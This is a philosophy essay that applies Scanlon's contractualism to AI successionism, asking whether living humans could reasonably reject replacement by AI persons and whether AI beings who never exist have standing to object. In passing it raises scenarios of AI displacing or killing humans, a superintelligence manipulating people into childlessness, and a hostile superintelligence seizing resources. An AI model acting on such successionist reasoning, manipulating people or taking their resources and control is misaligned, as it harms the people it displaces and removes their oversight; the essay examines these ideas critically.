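# Could existing people reasonably reject being replaced by AI, and can AI beings who do not yet exist object?

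## Replacement by AI and the contractualist test of wrongness

AI successionism is the view that it would be acceptable, or even good, for artificial intelligence to take humanity's place. Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) says that people who hold this view see AI as "our rightful heir" and are willing to hand the world over to it even if humans go extinct. In September 2025 Samuel attended an invitation-only symposium in New York, along with people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, on the idea of a "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond humans that people would want it to replace them. The organiser, an AI market researcher named Dan Faggella, likened humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness and suggested that a better carrier might take over. A researcher at a major AI company told Samuel that it would be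 fine if no humans survived, because AI systems have learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, defends a milder version. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued in four steps that succession to AI or AI-augmented humans is inevitable: no government or shared view directs the world as a whole; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they will not stop at the human level; and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He thinks people should be proud of this succession. In *The future of AI*, a lecture at UCLA, Sutton (2026) called AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe. Even if all four steps hold, they leave the moral question open, just as the inevitability of death doesn't make killing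 permissible. Sutton also told Patel that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people, which is a demanding moral condition.

It is not always clear what counts as endorsing replacement. In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system). According to Torres's *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), many readers took this as an endorsement of replacement, but IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) notes that Musk is still concerned about AI safety. Torres's *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) objects to the label "AI successionism" because it leaves out the many technologists who want digital beings to supplant our species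 but want those beings to be transformed versions of existing people. That hope raises different questions, because someone who survives a change into a digital being has not been replaced by one.

Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines "handoverism" as the belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over its future. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, found that many people in San Francisco's AI circles see rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better possible outcomes. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover, and adds that the general public strongly dislikes the idea.

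*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay by a critic of the movement, criticizes successionists for tending to skip the questions of who has the right to decide and whether replacement should go ahead if living humans do not agree to it. Contractualism is a moral theory well suited to both questions because it makes the wrongness of an act depend on what each person could reasonably refuse to accept.

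### Five forms of replacement

Replacement means that AI beings, the successors, take the place of humans, who die out or lose the resources and control they now have. Whether an AI could be conscious, or a person at all, is a separate dispute. Assuming that the successors are persons and that their lives go well gives successionism a fairer test.

Replacement could happen in very different ways. In replacement by killing, the successors or their makers kill the humans then alive. In replacement by displacement, humans live on, but the successors hold the resources and make the decisions. Sutton's fourth step and handover both describe something like this, although a benevolent ruler might leave people comfortable while taking away their control.

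In two further forms of replacement, people stop having children. Under imposed childlessness, people live out their lives in safety and keep what they own, but someone prevents them from having children, for instance by releasing an agent that makes everyone sterile. The last generation dies of old age and the successors inherit. Under voluntary childlessness, the outcome is the same, but each person freely decides not to have children, and nobody deceives or pressures them.

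The final case is replacement after a catastrophe. Suppose an asteroid or a pandemic will end humanity whatever anyone does, and the only open question is whether AI beings will live on afterwards. Building AI successors would then take no future away from humans.

An objection to one form of replacement may not apply to another. For example, "They would kill us" is a powerful objection to the first form but irrelevant to the last three.

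### How the test works

T. M. Scanlon set out his contractualism in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He voiced doubts about the theory in 2025, but most of the literature discusses the 1998 version. Its central formula, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* quotes in full, tests an act against principles meant to govern everyone's conduct. An act is wrong if such principles forbid it and nobody who was well informed and under no pressure could reasonably refuse to agree to them. In other words, an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that someone could reasonably reject.

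The agreement is hypothetical, since it depends on what people *could reasonably* reject, whether or not they do. Suikkanen's *Contractualism* explains why by comparing Scanlon's view with a simpler theory, on which an act is right whenever the people it affects actually accept the agent's justification. Some people are too modest. They think their own interests matter less than other people's and put up with bad treatment, so the simpler theory would make it right to treat them badly. Neither Scanlon's book nor these two guides to it discuss replacement by AI, so the application is new here, but it seems straightforward. The researcher who cheerfully told Samuel that human extinction was fine by him has not shown that a principle permitting it could not reasonably be rejected, even from his own position.

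To apply the formula, one first states a principle that would permit the act and the alternatives that would forbid or limit it. Suikkanen stresses that each principle comes with conditions, exceptions and a certain weight against other considerations, so "AI developers may replace humanity" is too crude to test. "AI developers may replace humanity if every living person has freely agreed" is a different principle from "AI developers may replace humanity if the successors would have better lives", and people would object to each on different grounds.

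The next step is to list the standpoints that each principle would create if people generally adopted it. A standpoint is a position described in general terms, such as "someone killed under this principle" or "someone who would like to kill but may not". General adoption matters because a principle also affects people indirectly. If a principle permitted killing for the sake of successors, even people who were never harmed would live knowing that others might permissibly kill them.

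One then looks for generic reasons to object from each standpoint, which are reasons anyone in that position would have, whatever their particular aims or tastes. Suikkanen's examples are bodily harm, being unable to rely on other people's assurances, and having no control over what happens to one's own body. A loss of well-being counts too, but Scanlon does not require all other reasons to be expressed in terms of well-being. People can also object to how a principle distributes burdens. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a lawn survives as long as nine people in ten keep off it, and a principle lets the members of a privileged racial minority walk on it. Someone outside that minority can object even if the principle they prefer would keep everyone off the grass, because the permission treats race as a good ground for privilege.

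Under the contractualist test, nobody may reject a principle on the ground that it permits wrongdoing. The test is meant to determine what is wrong, so that objection would be circular. A critic of replacement therefore cannot start by calling it murder, and has to describe what the killing does to the person killed.

Even a serious objection to a principle is not enough to make rejecting it reasonable, because every alternative may be worse for somebody else. If a principle burdens me but each alternative would burden someone else more, a reasonable person in my place would withdraw the objection. We therefore compare the strongest objection that any single person has to the principle permitting replacement with the strongest objection that any single person has to each alternative. No one can reasonably reject the principle whose strongest individual objection is the weakest.

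Suikkanen's example is an unnamed act that is mildly amusing to do, trivially harmful to its victim on any one occasion, and seriously harmful to people who suffer it repeatedly. Mocking a colleague's accent fits this description. One principle permits such mockery and another forbids it, and each is assessed from the standpoints of people who enjoy the joke and people with an accent. Under the permitting principle, someone with an accent may hear the joke every working day for years, which gives them a generic reason to object, because repeated humiliation is a burden whatever one's plans in life. Under the forbidding principle, the joker loses a little fun. The objection to the humiliation is much stronger, so the colleague can reasonably reject the permitting principle, nobody can reasonably reject the forbidding one, and the mockery is wrong. The many small harms add up here, but only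 within one person's life.

### What cannot count as an objection

Scanlon's contractualism compares the objections of single individuals, one at a time, and does not add up harms and benefits across people. Derek Parfit, who criticised the theory and tried to improve it, named this the individualist restriction. In Scanlon's best-known illustration, the choice is between letting an innocent person suffer electric shocks and interrupting a televised match that millions of viewers are enjoying. Suppose the shocks reduce the victim's well-being by 100 units and the interruption reduces that of each of ten million viewers by one unit. A utilitarian, who adds up everyone's gains and losses, compares ten million with 100 and lets the broadcast continue, whereas a contractualist compares one with 100 and stops it. The number of people affected matters mainly as a tie-breaker, when the strongest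 objections on each side are equally strong.

This matters for successionism because the case for it relies heavily on large numbers. AI successors might outnumber humans by a factor of millions, but on Scanlon's theory their number alone would give them no advantage over a single human who faces death. Each successor's objection, if successors have any, would have to be as strong by itself as that person's.

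The other restriction Parfit names, the impersonalist restriction, rules out appeals to the value of an outcome apart from its effect on anyone. In Scanlon's words, "impersonal values are not themselves grounds for reasonable rejection". A person may object to a principle because they would lose happiness of their own, but not because the universe would contain less happiness, beauty or intelligence if people followed it. Faggella's flame of consciousness looks like an impersonal value of this sort, as does any value Sutton sees from what he calls "the point of view of the universe". The good that the philosopher Derek Shiller appeals to when he argues that humanity should make way for artificial beings with better lives also looks impersonal, at least on a natural reading.

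Parfit thought that Scanlon should drop both restrictions. On his revised version, people could reject a principle because it would fail to make things go best, and contractualism would then agree with a form of consequentialism, the family of theories on which outcomes determine what is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the reply that anyone drawn to contractualism because it protects the individual against the combined interests of others will see this revision as giving up the point of the theory. The choice between the two versions matters greatly for replacement, because with both restrictions in place, the considerations successionists favour most count only if they can be put as somebody's own objection.

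### Why justifiability matters, and to whom

A theory of wrongness should also explain why anyone should care about avoiding it. Suikkanen presents this as a dilemma that goes back to H. A. Prichard. The answer "because it is wrong" explains nothing, while an answer like "because others will shun you" gives a reason that is not what keeps a decent person from being cruel. Scanlon responds by appealing to a relationship that is worth having for its own sake, which he calls mutual recognition. Persons can weigh reasons and ask for justifications. Respecting that capacity means treating them only in ways one could justify to them, on principles they could not reasonably reject. Scanlon holds that people stand in this relationship even to strangers, simply as fellow rational beings.

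A being of any species, or of none, could have rational agency. According to Vox, Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 for resisting a takeover by digital minds. The charge does not fit a contractualist critic of replacement, because a human who objects to a principle permitting the killing of humans cites what any person loses by being killed. An AI person, once one exists, could object to being killed on the same grounds.

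The theory is also limited to what we owe to each other, which Scanlon accepts is not the whole of morality. If humanity died out because people chose not to have children, and nobody could reasonably reject the principle on which they acted, then nobody would have wronged anyone. A contractualist can still say that the extinction might be a terrible loss, but would have to draw on some other part of ethics to explain why.

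### Existing, future and merely possible beings

Contractualists need a rule for deciding whose standpoints to include. Philosophers say that a being has standing if a principle must be justifiable to it, so that its objections count. Replacement involves three kinds of beings. Existing beings are alive now. Future beings do not exist yet but will. Merely possible beings would exist if people made certain choices, but never will because people choose otherwise.

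Imagine that humanity will decide in 2050 whether to make way for AI successors by voluntary childlessness. Seen from today, with no AI persons yet in existence, the beings concerned fall into these classes:

| | If humanity carries on | If replacement goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A woman alive today | existing | existing |
| A boy born in 2040, before the decision | future | future |
| A girl born in 2090 only if people go on having children | future | merely possible |
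| An AI person created in 2090 only if humanity makes way | merely possible | future |

The decision doesn't change the status of the woman or the boy, but it determines whether the girl or the AI person is merely possible. Being merely possible therefore doesn't set AI beings apart from humans, and nobody could detect it by studying the being in question. Until people have decided, nobody can say whether the girl or the AI person will be the one who never lives.

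This is a problem for both successionists and defenders of humanity. Successionists may want to speak for the trillions of AI beings who will miss out on life if humanity holds on to its place, while defenders of humanity may want to speak for the unborn generations whom replacement would prevent. Both appeal to beings who will never exist if the decision goes against them, and giving standing to one group but not the other would take a further argument. The form of replacement also matters, because after a catastrophe that ends humanity anyway, the girl of 2090 is not born on either option and only the AI person's existence is still at stake.

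## What existing people could object to in each form of replacement

Nobody disputes that people alive now have standing to object. If contractualism condemns every form of replacement, then for each principle that permits replacement, some living person must have an objection strong enough to make it reasonable to reject that principle.

In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) asked a similar question about extinction in general. She considered four reasons why human extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, mean the loss of rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or death, and involve various psychological traumas.

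She argues that a contractualist can admit only the last two. People who are never born cannot object, and the loss of civilization, apart from its effect on anyone, is an impersonal matter of the kind Scanlon excludes. Pain, death and trauma happen to particular people, who can complain of them on their own behalf. On her view, if a principle permitting extinction did not harm current people's interests against their will, nobody could reasonably reject it, and the extinction would not be wrong. This test permits an extinction that everybody freely chooses and nobody suffers from, but not one that kills people. Her doctoral thesis, *What We Owe to Future People* (2015), similarly held that the end of humanity might be bad but could not be an injustice if there was nobody to whom it was unjust.

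Extending this argument to AI goes beyond her paper. If the successors are persons with good lives, then rational life and civilization continue, and a great many AI persons come into existence in place of the humans who are never born. Successionists can therefore answer the two reasons that contractualists set aside anyway, but not the other two, because a man whom the successors kill in 2050 loses just as much whether or not they go on to live well.

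Torres distinguishes going extinct, which is a process, from being extinct, which is the state that follows, much as dying differs from being dead. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad or wrong only to the extent that the process is. Further-loss views also count what is lost by being extinct, such as all the happiness, art and science that would have followed. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, held a further-loss view and thought that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest of conceivable crimes. Pro-extinctionists think being extinct would be an improvement, though most of them condemn any violent way of getting there. Torres counts Scanlon's contractualism as an equivalence view about wrongness, so a contractualist who wants to condemn replacement has to find something wrong with the process.

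### Killing, displacement and forced sterility

Existing people could object most clearly to being killed, because the victim loses the rest of her life, and few objections to any principle are stronger. The objection would hold even if the successors killed everyone in their sleep, without warning, so that nobody felt pain or dread. Epicureans, who think that death does not harm the person who dies, might see nothing bad in this, but Scanlon's test doesn't limit people to complaints about their experiences, and the sleepers had plans for the years they would lose. People who want the successors to take over have only a weak objection to a ban on killing, since they would have to wait at most about a century for everyone now living to die of other causes.

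The strength of the objection to displacement depends on how much people lose. In a bad version, AI workers and AI owners outbid humans for land, energy and food, and a man with nothing left to sell starves. His objection is hardly weaker than if he had been killed quickly. In a gentle version, a benevolent AI keeps everyone housed and healthy, and people lose only their say in how things are run. Someone living comfortably under that AI can still object that she has no control over the rules she lives under, and no remedy if the AI stops being benevolent. But someone in a brutal dictatorship already has no say and might gain a great deal from a kinder ruler, so he could object to a principle that kept humans in charge everywhere. A principle that allowed AI to rule only people who had consented, and who could withdraw their consent, would answer both objections.

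Some kinds of displacement would take almost nothing from living people. One commenter on Panickssery's *Why I am not a successionist* (2025) proposed dividing up the universe. People who want ordinary human lives for their friends and families would get everything within a billion light years, and people with transhumanist aims, who hope to surpass the human form through technology, would get the rest. Another reader asked whether the first group even cares about anything outside the solar system. Living people seem to have little ground to object, on their own behalf, to successors settling galaxies that neither they nor anyone they know could ever reach.

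Under imposed childlessness nobody dies early, and someone who never wanted children might not notice anything for years. She can still object, because somebody has altered her body without asking her and removed a choice that people often change their minds about. For those who do want children, the loss is among the worst short of death. A principle forbidding forced sterility burdens only those who want humans to be gone sooner, and they remain free to try persuasion. As with killing, the objection to a principle permitting the act is much stronger than the objection to one forbidding it.

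The last generation would also grow old with no younger people to nurse them or produce their food. AI successors could do this work, so if this were the only loss, kind successors could make up for it.

### What the last generation would lose

Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, finds it incredible that robot carers would let people face the end of humanity calmly. By "the afterlife" he means other people living on after one's own death. He asks his readers to imagine knowing that they will live a normal span, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. He thinks that most of us would feel profound dismay, and that many of our projects would seem less worth pursuing. A cancer researcher, for example, works towards a cure that she may not live to see. If the earth is about to end, the cure will probably never come, and even if it came tomorrow it would help patients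 only for a short time.

Part of the dismay is grief for loved ones who would die in the collision. To set that aside, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has given birth for more than twenty-five years. Everyone can live out a normal life, as under imposed childlessness, yet James describes widespread apathy and despair. People lose interest even in sex, and the government opens pornography shops to revive it. Scheffler doesn't insist on these details, but his "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to engage in them and become emotionally detached from them. He has in mind projects with distant goals, books and music made for future audiences, traditions meant to hand something on, and work for the survival of a people or community. Even reading a novel or eating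 an excellent meal might offer less, because we may think of a good life as having a place in a chain of generations. Relief from severe pain would still matter as much as ever, and friendship would probably remain important too.

Contractualism needs objections based on losses to particular people, and Scheffler's conjecture describes the end of humanity as such a loss, though he was not writing about the theory. The cancer researcher can object that her life's work has lost its point, which is a reason she has on her own behalf, regardless of humanity's value in general.

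People could suffer this loss without any distress. Finneron-Burns's fourth reason concerns trauma, which someone planning replacement could avoid causing by keeping the plan secret. Scheffler imagines a drug that would make people falsely believe that humanity will continue. He thinks we would not regard taking it as being as good as humanity actually continuing, because we think the value of what we do depends on whether there will in fact be later people. If we are right about that, the researcher has an objection to secret replacement even if she dies content. Scheffler admits that we might be wrong. He finds it implausible that cancer research would keep its value if humanity had no future, but is less certain about intellectual work such as history and philosophy.

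Others doubt Scheffler's conjecture. Altshuler's *Bootstrapping the Afterlife* reports Harry Frankfurt's view that painting a marvellous picture or writing a string quartet could be enormously satisfying even if nobody would be around to admire it after doomsday. Altshuler answers that someone could still think philosophy valuable but see no point in producing more of it. He imagines Frankfurt alone with a quill and scroll on an island that will sink before anyone finds it, and suspects that most people in that position would not bother to write a reply to Scheffler. Neither side has evidence about how people would react, and reactions would surely differ, so the objection is hard to weigh, although it seems too strong to dismiss.

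Replacement also differs from plain extinction because somebody comes afterwards. In a footnote, Scheffler asks whether a new species of nonhuman persons would restore our confidence in what we do. He thinks it might provide some consolation, depending on what the newcomers were like and how their history was related to ours, but he doubts that it would seem as good as human survival. Friends, children and communities who outlive us let us imagine a future in which we would still be socially at home, and he doubts that a strange species could do the same. If the successors were AI persons, the loss would vary by project. The cancer researcher's work would end unless the successors had some use for human biology. A village festival would probably end too, while a mathematician might find better readers than she ever had.

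Altshuler's own view is that people care about those who come after them largely because they hope to survive, in part, through the traces they leave in other minds. Other animals would be a weak substitute for human descendants because they could not respond to anything individual in our lives. Altshuler does not discuss AI, but AI persons who had learned from human writing could respond to a particular author or follow a particular teacher's advice. If Altshuler is right about why later people matter to us, the last generation would lose less if AI persons replaced it than if the earth were left empty.

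### When people freely stop having children

Existing people may have no reasonable objection to being replaced through voluntary childlessness. Nobody dies early or loses control over their body, and anyone who wants a child may have one. By Finneron-Burns's rule, nobody could reasonably reject a principle that lets humanity end this way, as long as no one suffers for it against their will.

This proviso is harder to meet than it looks, because each person decides only whether to have children themselves, not whether humanity continues. Suppose a woman of eighty has spent her life building up a school, and it closes because everyone younger than her decides not to have children. She did not choose this, and Scheffler's argument gives her a real objection. But a principle that guaranteed her pupils would have to require somebody to have children. A younger woman forced to go through pregnancy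 and bring up a child she did not want would have a much stronger objection, so the founder cannot reasonably reject a principle that leaves people free to decide. She might reasonably insist on something milder, such as everyone sharing the costs of raising children with those willing to have them, though this will not save the school if nobody is willing.

The case is harder when a few people do want children. Estimates of the smallest human population with enough genetic diversity to last range from about 150 to 40,000, so the descendants of a few hundred parents could still die out. These parents could complain that other people's choices had made their families' future impossible. The complaint is serious, and they could fairly ask for help, such as stored eggs and sperm from people who would rather not be parents, but not that others be made to become parents.

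"Freely" is also a demanding condition. Torres imagines a superintelligent AI, highly skilled at social manipulation, that convinces everyone it is wrong to have children. If it used good arguments and no coercion, those who hold an equivalence view would presumably have no complaint about the resulting extinction. But if it exploited people's fears and weaknesses, the result would be much closer to imposed childlessness, even without a sterilising agent. Pressure could also come from other humans. One commenter on Panickssery's post thought it plausible that most people would eventually regard creating an unenhanced human as child abuse. A couple who gave up on parenthood because they feared prosecution or their neighbours' contempt would not have chosen freely in the sense the argument needs.

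In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2020), Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue that even a unanimous decision to die out would wrong people in earlier generations who gave up their lives, health or livelihoods for the good of posterity. On their view, the decision would wrong these people by making their sacrifices less worthwhile.

This counts in Scanlon's test only if the dead can have objections. They plausibly can, because, as Scheffler points out, we care about things other than our own experiences, including events we will not live to see, which is why people write wills. A soldier who died in 1944 so that later generations could live in freedom had an interest in there being such generations. But his objection seems too weak to defeat the principle permitting voluntary childlessness. Several generations have already benefited from his sacrifice, and honouring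 it for ever would again mean requiring living people to have children they do not want. Some of these sacrifices might also still serve their purpose after replacement. Someone who died to protect her grandchildren did not die for AI persons, but someone who went to prison for free inquiry might have been glad of any successors who continued it.

### Preferring one's own kind

Many people resist replacement simply because they want humans to go on, and lost projects have little to do with it. This preference is central to Panickssery's case. She agrees that it would be hard to justify a theory of value on which only biological humans count, but she opposes replacement because she prefers her own kind, a preference she describes as hardwired in her by biology. She also prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits, and she would not sterilise or kill them so that smarter, kinder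 and happier people could take their place. She would, however, accept a very gradual improvement of humanity in which each generation comes from the last and endorses the next. If extinction were nearly inevitable, she would think it worth trying to build a worthy AI successor.

Whether a contractualist can use this depends on whether the preference is a personal reason or an impersonal one. In her replies to readers, Panickssery treats it as personal. She says it would be weird to tell other people that they should prefer her family to their own. She does expect others to share an interest in having the right to prefer their own families, and in the survival of the species. The first interest fits Scanlon's theory well. He counts only generic reasons, so one woman's fondness for her brother carries no special weight. But nearly everyone has people they love and would hate to lose, or hopes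 to have a family some day. Almost anyone would therefore have an objection to a principle that let others remove those people to make room for better ones.

Wanting the human species to survive may not give an existing person grounds to reject replacement. Suppose the last humans die peacefully in 2400, long after everyone Panickssery knows has died, and AI successors replace them. She might say that this prospect gives her life less point now, which is Scheffler's argument again. But if she would object even if her own life lost no value, she is expressing a view about what the universe should contain. A contractualist has to treat that as an impersonal reason, like Faggella's wish for consciousness to continue. Most humans probably share her view, but under the individualist restriction their billions of mild preferences cannot be added together to make one strong objection.

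A participant in the same discussion objected that being hardwired does not make a preference worth much. He said he has a hardwired preference for hurting people who oppose him, which he works hard to sideline. For contractualists, the origin of a preference settles little, because they consider what acting on it would do to others. Acting on a wish to hurt opponents injures somebody, whereas a wish that one's family should live only requires other people not to kill or sterilise them.

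Anyone may object to being killed, whatever their species and whatever they think of their own kind. This could explain why a case in the Astral Codex Ten essay *Should The Future Be Human?* seems to support a preference for humans. In it, technologically advanced aliens, presumably conscious and with hopes and dreams like ours, plan to kill all humans and take the earth's resources. The essay predicts that even Larry Page would side with the humans, and asks whether it would be racist of Native Americans not to want English colonists to wipe them out, which it plainly would not. Testing whether the preference for humans has any force of its own requires a case without killing, such as one in which the aliens arrive after the last human has died of old age. Objecting to their arrival then looks much more like an opinion about who ought to own the earth.

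### Objections to a ban on successors

People can also object to principles that forbid replacement. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, expect that many would want an artificial successor of their own, a humanoid robot that takes on their memories, character and habits. Some would think they deserved one or that it would be useful to future society, and others would like to continue in another form, as parents do through their children. A reader of Panickssery's post thought it entirely possible that people could create beings who would evoke more love than humans do, though he would want to meet them before accepting them as successors.

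A complete ban on creating AI persons would be a real burden for some people, such as an infertile man who longs to bring up an AI child. It would deny him the only kind of parenthood he can hope for, though it would not injure him physically as a sterilising agent would. People who cared little about AI either way could not dismiss this burden by saying that artificial children make them uncomfortable.

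His objection is still not enough to support the successionists' case, because he can have the child he wants without anyone else dying, losing their home or giving up children of their own. A principle that lets people create AI persons while protecting humans from killing, coercion and dispossession would fully meet his objection. Similarly, a patient who hopes that advanced AI will cure her disease could reject a ban on medical AI, but her cure does not depend on humanity being replaced.

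Protecting existing people might have to include limiting the number of AI beings. If millions of people created AI children, and those children could copy themselves, the AI beings might come to own most of the land and hold most of the votes, even if no one planned it. The humans they displaced would have the same objections as before. A cap on copying would burden people who want AI children, but far less than a ban on creating them would.

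### Successors as insurance

Lavazza and Vilaça hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and should be preserved. They would accept successors only if a slow-moving threat, such as irreversible climate change or an incurable virus, brought humanity close to extinction. The successors would be robots that learn to imitate individual people, as the robot Klara learns to imitate a sick girl in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. A machine-learning algorithm would help choose the traits to pass on, presumably including rationality and an aversion to harming others. Lavazza and Vilaça accept that these robots would probably not be conscious in the way humans are, and that in that case they would preserve only part of the value of a human world.

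In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a reply to Lavazza and Vilaça, Erler (2024) calls their proposal a form of insurance policy. He worries that it accepts extinction too quickly, when the same effort might go into preventing it. He also argues that it would be unreliable against a hostile superintelligence, which might want the successors' computing power for itself. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of successors might stop such a system, but Erler answers that any AI able to do this could probably have saved the humans as well. He grants, however, that prevention may fail and that refusing to plan for the worst would be irresponsible.

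Erler's other doubt is about robots without consciousness. He thinks few people would choose to live extra years as a sleepwalker, even if they wrote great books in that state, and that a world of unconscious machines might be worth just as little. The case for the insurance is much stronger if the successors are conscious, as assumed here.

Existing people have little to object to in the proposal if the catastrophe really is unavoidable. The virus or the climate kills them, and the successors take nothing from them. Some of the last humans might even be glad that somebody would read their letters. A principle forbidding successors in these circumstances would deprive them of that comfort without sparing anyone a comparable loss.

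Erler's point about wasted effort is the main exception. If money for robots came out of the budget for vaccines or shelters, someone could die who would otherwise have lived, and that person would have as strong an objection as any victim of killing. A principle permitting insurance would therefore have to limit spending on successors to money that could not be used for rescue.

People could also object to the way the successors were chosen. Lavazza and Vilaça think it unlikely that anyone could build billions of sophisticated robots, and ask whether only young people should have copies and whether criminals should be excluded. Someone the planners passed over because of her race could reject that way of choosing, even though she would die before the robots took over. Someone whose memories the planners copied without asking could object too.

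## Whether an AI being that will never exist can object

The existing people who want replacement have only weak objections to a ban on it, so successionists might do better to argue on behalf of the successors themselves. An AI person who would have lived happily for a thousand years but is never made seems to miss out on more than any human could lose. If such a being could object, it might reasonably reject the principles that protect humans.

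### Scanlon's limit on standing

Scanlon gives standing to everyone who has existed, exists now or will exist, and to nobody else. In a passage that Finneron-Burns quotes, he includes "any actual human being". A girl who will be born in 2140 counts as actual, although nobody can yet tell who she is, but someone who would have existed only if people had chosen differently does not count.

Scanlon bases standing on what a being is like, not on what it can do for others. Finneron-Burns illustrates this with a homeless man who has severe disabilities. He cannot reward people for treating him well or punish them for treating him badly, yet they still have reason to act in ways they could justify to him. Future people, who can never repay anyone living now, have standing for the same reason. They only need to have, at some time, a life that can go well or badly, consciousness, the capacity to feel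 pain, and attitudes that respond to reasons, such as beliefs and intentions.

Both writers have humans in mind, and Finneron-Burns says at one point that the only condition is belonging to the human species at some time. But an AI person would have every capacity on her list, so it would be arbitrary to exclude AI successors who will exist. Scanlon's limit excludes only beings who will never exist.

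Successionists cannot avoid the limit by appointing a trustee to speak for AI beings that will never exist. Scanlon thinks a trustee might represent animals, which feel pain but cannot assess principles. Finneron-Burns thinks future people do not need trustees, because the test never required anyone to be present and argue. A trustee reasons on behalf of a being that cannot reason for itself, but if an AI being will never exist, there is no one for the trustee to represent.

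### Ann and Ben

Suppose Ann is a human who is alive now and has 40 good years ahead of her. Ben is an AI person whom engineers could build, but only with the land, power and money that Ann lives on. If they build him, Ann dies and Ben has 1,000 good years. If they don't, Ann lives out her life and Ben never exists. One principle permits the engineers to build Ben, and another forbids it. For simplicity, assume every good year counts equally.

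With Scanlon's limit in place, the objections are as follows:

| | Objection to permitting | Objection to forbidding |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | loses 40 years | none |
| Ben | none: he exists and lives well | none: he never exists |
| Strongest objection | 40 years | none |

Ann can reasonably reject the permitting principle, and nobody can reasonably reject the forbidding one. It would be wrong to build Ben.

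Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, describe a rival view, which they do not share, on which never existing is equal in value to living a neutral life, one that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. If the engineers leave Ben unbuilt, he counts as having a life at level zero when he could have had 1,000 good years:

| | Objection to permitting | Objection to forbidding |
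|---|---|---|
| Ann | loses 40 years | none |
| Ben | none: he exists and lives well | loses 1,000 years |
| Strongest objection | 40 years | 1,000 years |

Now Ben can reasonably reject the principle that protects Ann, and the engineers may take what she lives on. The verdict has reversed, although the facts about both lives are the same.

Ben's claim alone outweighs Ann's. The individualist restriction stops a trillion successors from combining their claims against a human, but a single successor can still have a stronger claim than hers. Ann could fairly say that she would lose more than years, since the engineers would be dispossessing and killing her, and Scanlon's theory allows her to add this to her objection. But it would have to make her objection 25 times as strong just to equal Ben's, and the engineers might find a way to make Ben last longer, which would strengthen his claim further.

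Scanlon's limit is not quite enough to produce the first table. It gives standing to anyone who will exist, but the engineers are deciding whether Ben will exist. If they are going to build him, he has full standing, and he might object to the forbidding principle because engineers who followed it would never have made him. If they are not going to build him, he has no standing and only Ann's objection remains. Building Ben would then be permissible if the engineers were going to do it and wrong if they were not, so the limit cannot guide an engineer who is still deciding.

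### Burdens that nobody bears

Finneron-Burns fills this gap by asking who would bear the burden of a principle if people followed it. If the engineers follow the forbidding principle, Ben never exists, so nobody goes without anything. If they follow the permitting principle, Ben exists and has nothing to complain about. He may be very glad that the engineers didn't follow the forbidding principle, but he never bears a burden under it, so he has no grounds to reject it.

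She adds that non-existence is not a standpoint, because nobody could occupy it. To treat it as one, we would have to imagine possible people who already have settled identities and are waiting to exist.

A defender of Ben might reply that Scanlon's standpoints don't belong to particular individuals. The philosopher Rahul Kumar treats a standpoint as a type of person, defined by a set of characteristics and interests that real individuals might turn out to have. *Navigating Nonidentity* calls this the types-of-persons approach. One such type could be "an AI person with a thousand good years ahead". If that type's interests include being alive, perhaps someone of that type could reject any principle under which no such person would ever exist.

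Finneron-Burns, who otherwise likes Kumar's approach, answers that existence cannot be one of the interests in the cluster, because someone has to exist before she can have any interests. Bringing her into existence creates a being with interests rather than satisfying an interest she already had. Finneron-Burns draws on Rivka Weinberg, who calls existence neutral for this reason and argues that never having any interests cannot be against anyone's interests.

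Once Ben was running, he would have as much interest in staying alive as Ann has, and he could reject a principle that let people switch him off. But this does not imply that he had an interest in starting to live, because before then there was no Ben to have one.

### A position that no one could be in

Scanlon's appeal to mutual recognition also supports the limit, since we cannot have a relationship with someone who never exists. Katz points out in *Contractualism, person-affecting wrongness and the non-identity problem* that such relations hold between actual people. Katz is mainly concerned with people who do come to exist, because the non-identity problem is the difficulty of explaining how a choice wrongs people who would not have existed without it. Some of the paper's examples still help with Ben's case.

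In one of them, Abraham drives home drunk and passes Bill on an otherwise empty road without hitting him. Abraham seems to have wronged Bill by putting him at risk. In a second version, Bill thinks of driving that way to visit a friend but stays at home. Katz finds it odd to say that Abraham wrongs Bill in this version. Similarly, someone too lazy to salt an icy path does not wrong anyone if nobody walks on it all winter.

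These cases help answer an argument that Beard and Kaczmarek mention and trace to Kumar. A negligent person can wrong someone who escapes harm by luck, so wronging does not require harm. By the same reasoning, the engineers could wrong Ben by ignoring his interests, even though he never exists to suffer for it. But the person who escaped harm was present and at risk. Abraham put Bill at risk when Bill was on the road, but not when Bill was at home. An unbuilt Ben is even less at risk than Bill at home, who at least has interests that someone could ignore.

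Successionists might also appeal to Katz's view that Abraham acts wrongly even when the road is empty, because he breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. If an act can be wrong without wronging anyone in particular, perhaps refusing to create Ben is wrong in the same way. But the principle against drunk driving exists because drivers who ignored it would often meet someone on the road. Drunk drivers would sometimes narrowly miss other drivers, who could then object. No matter how often engineers decline to build AI persons, there will never be an uncreated person who could object.

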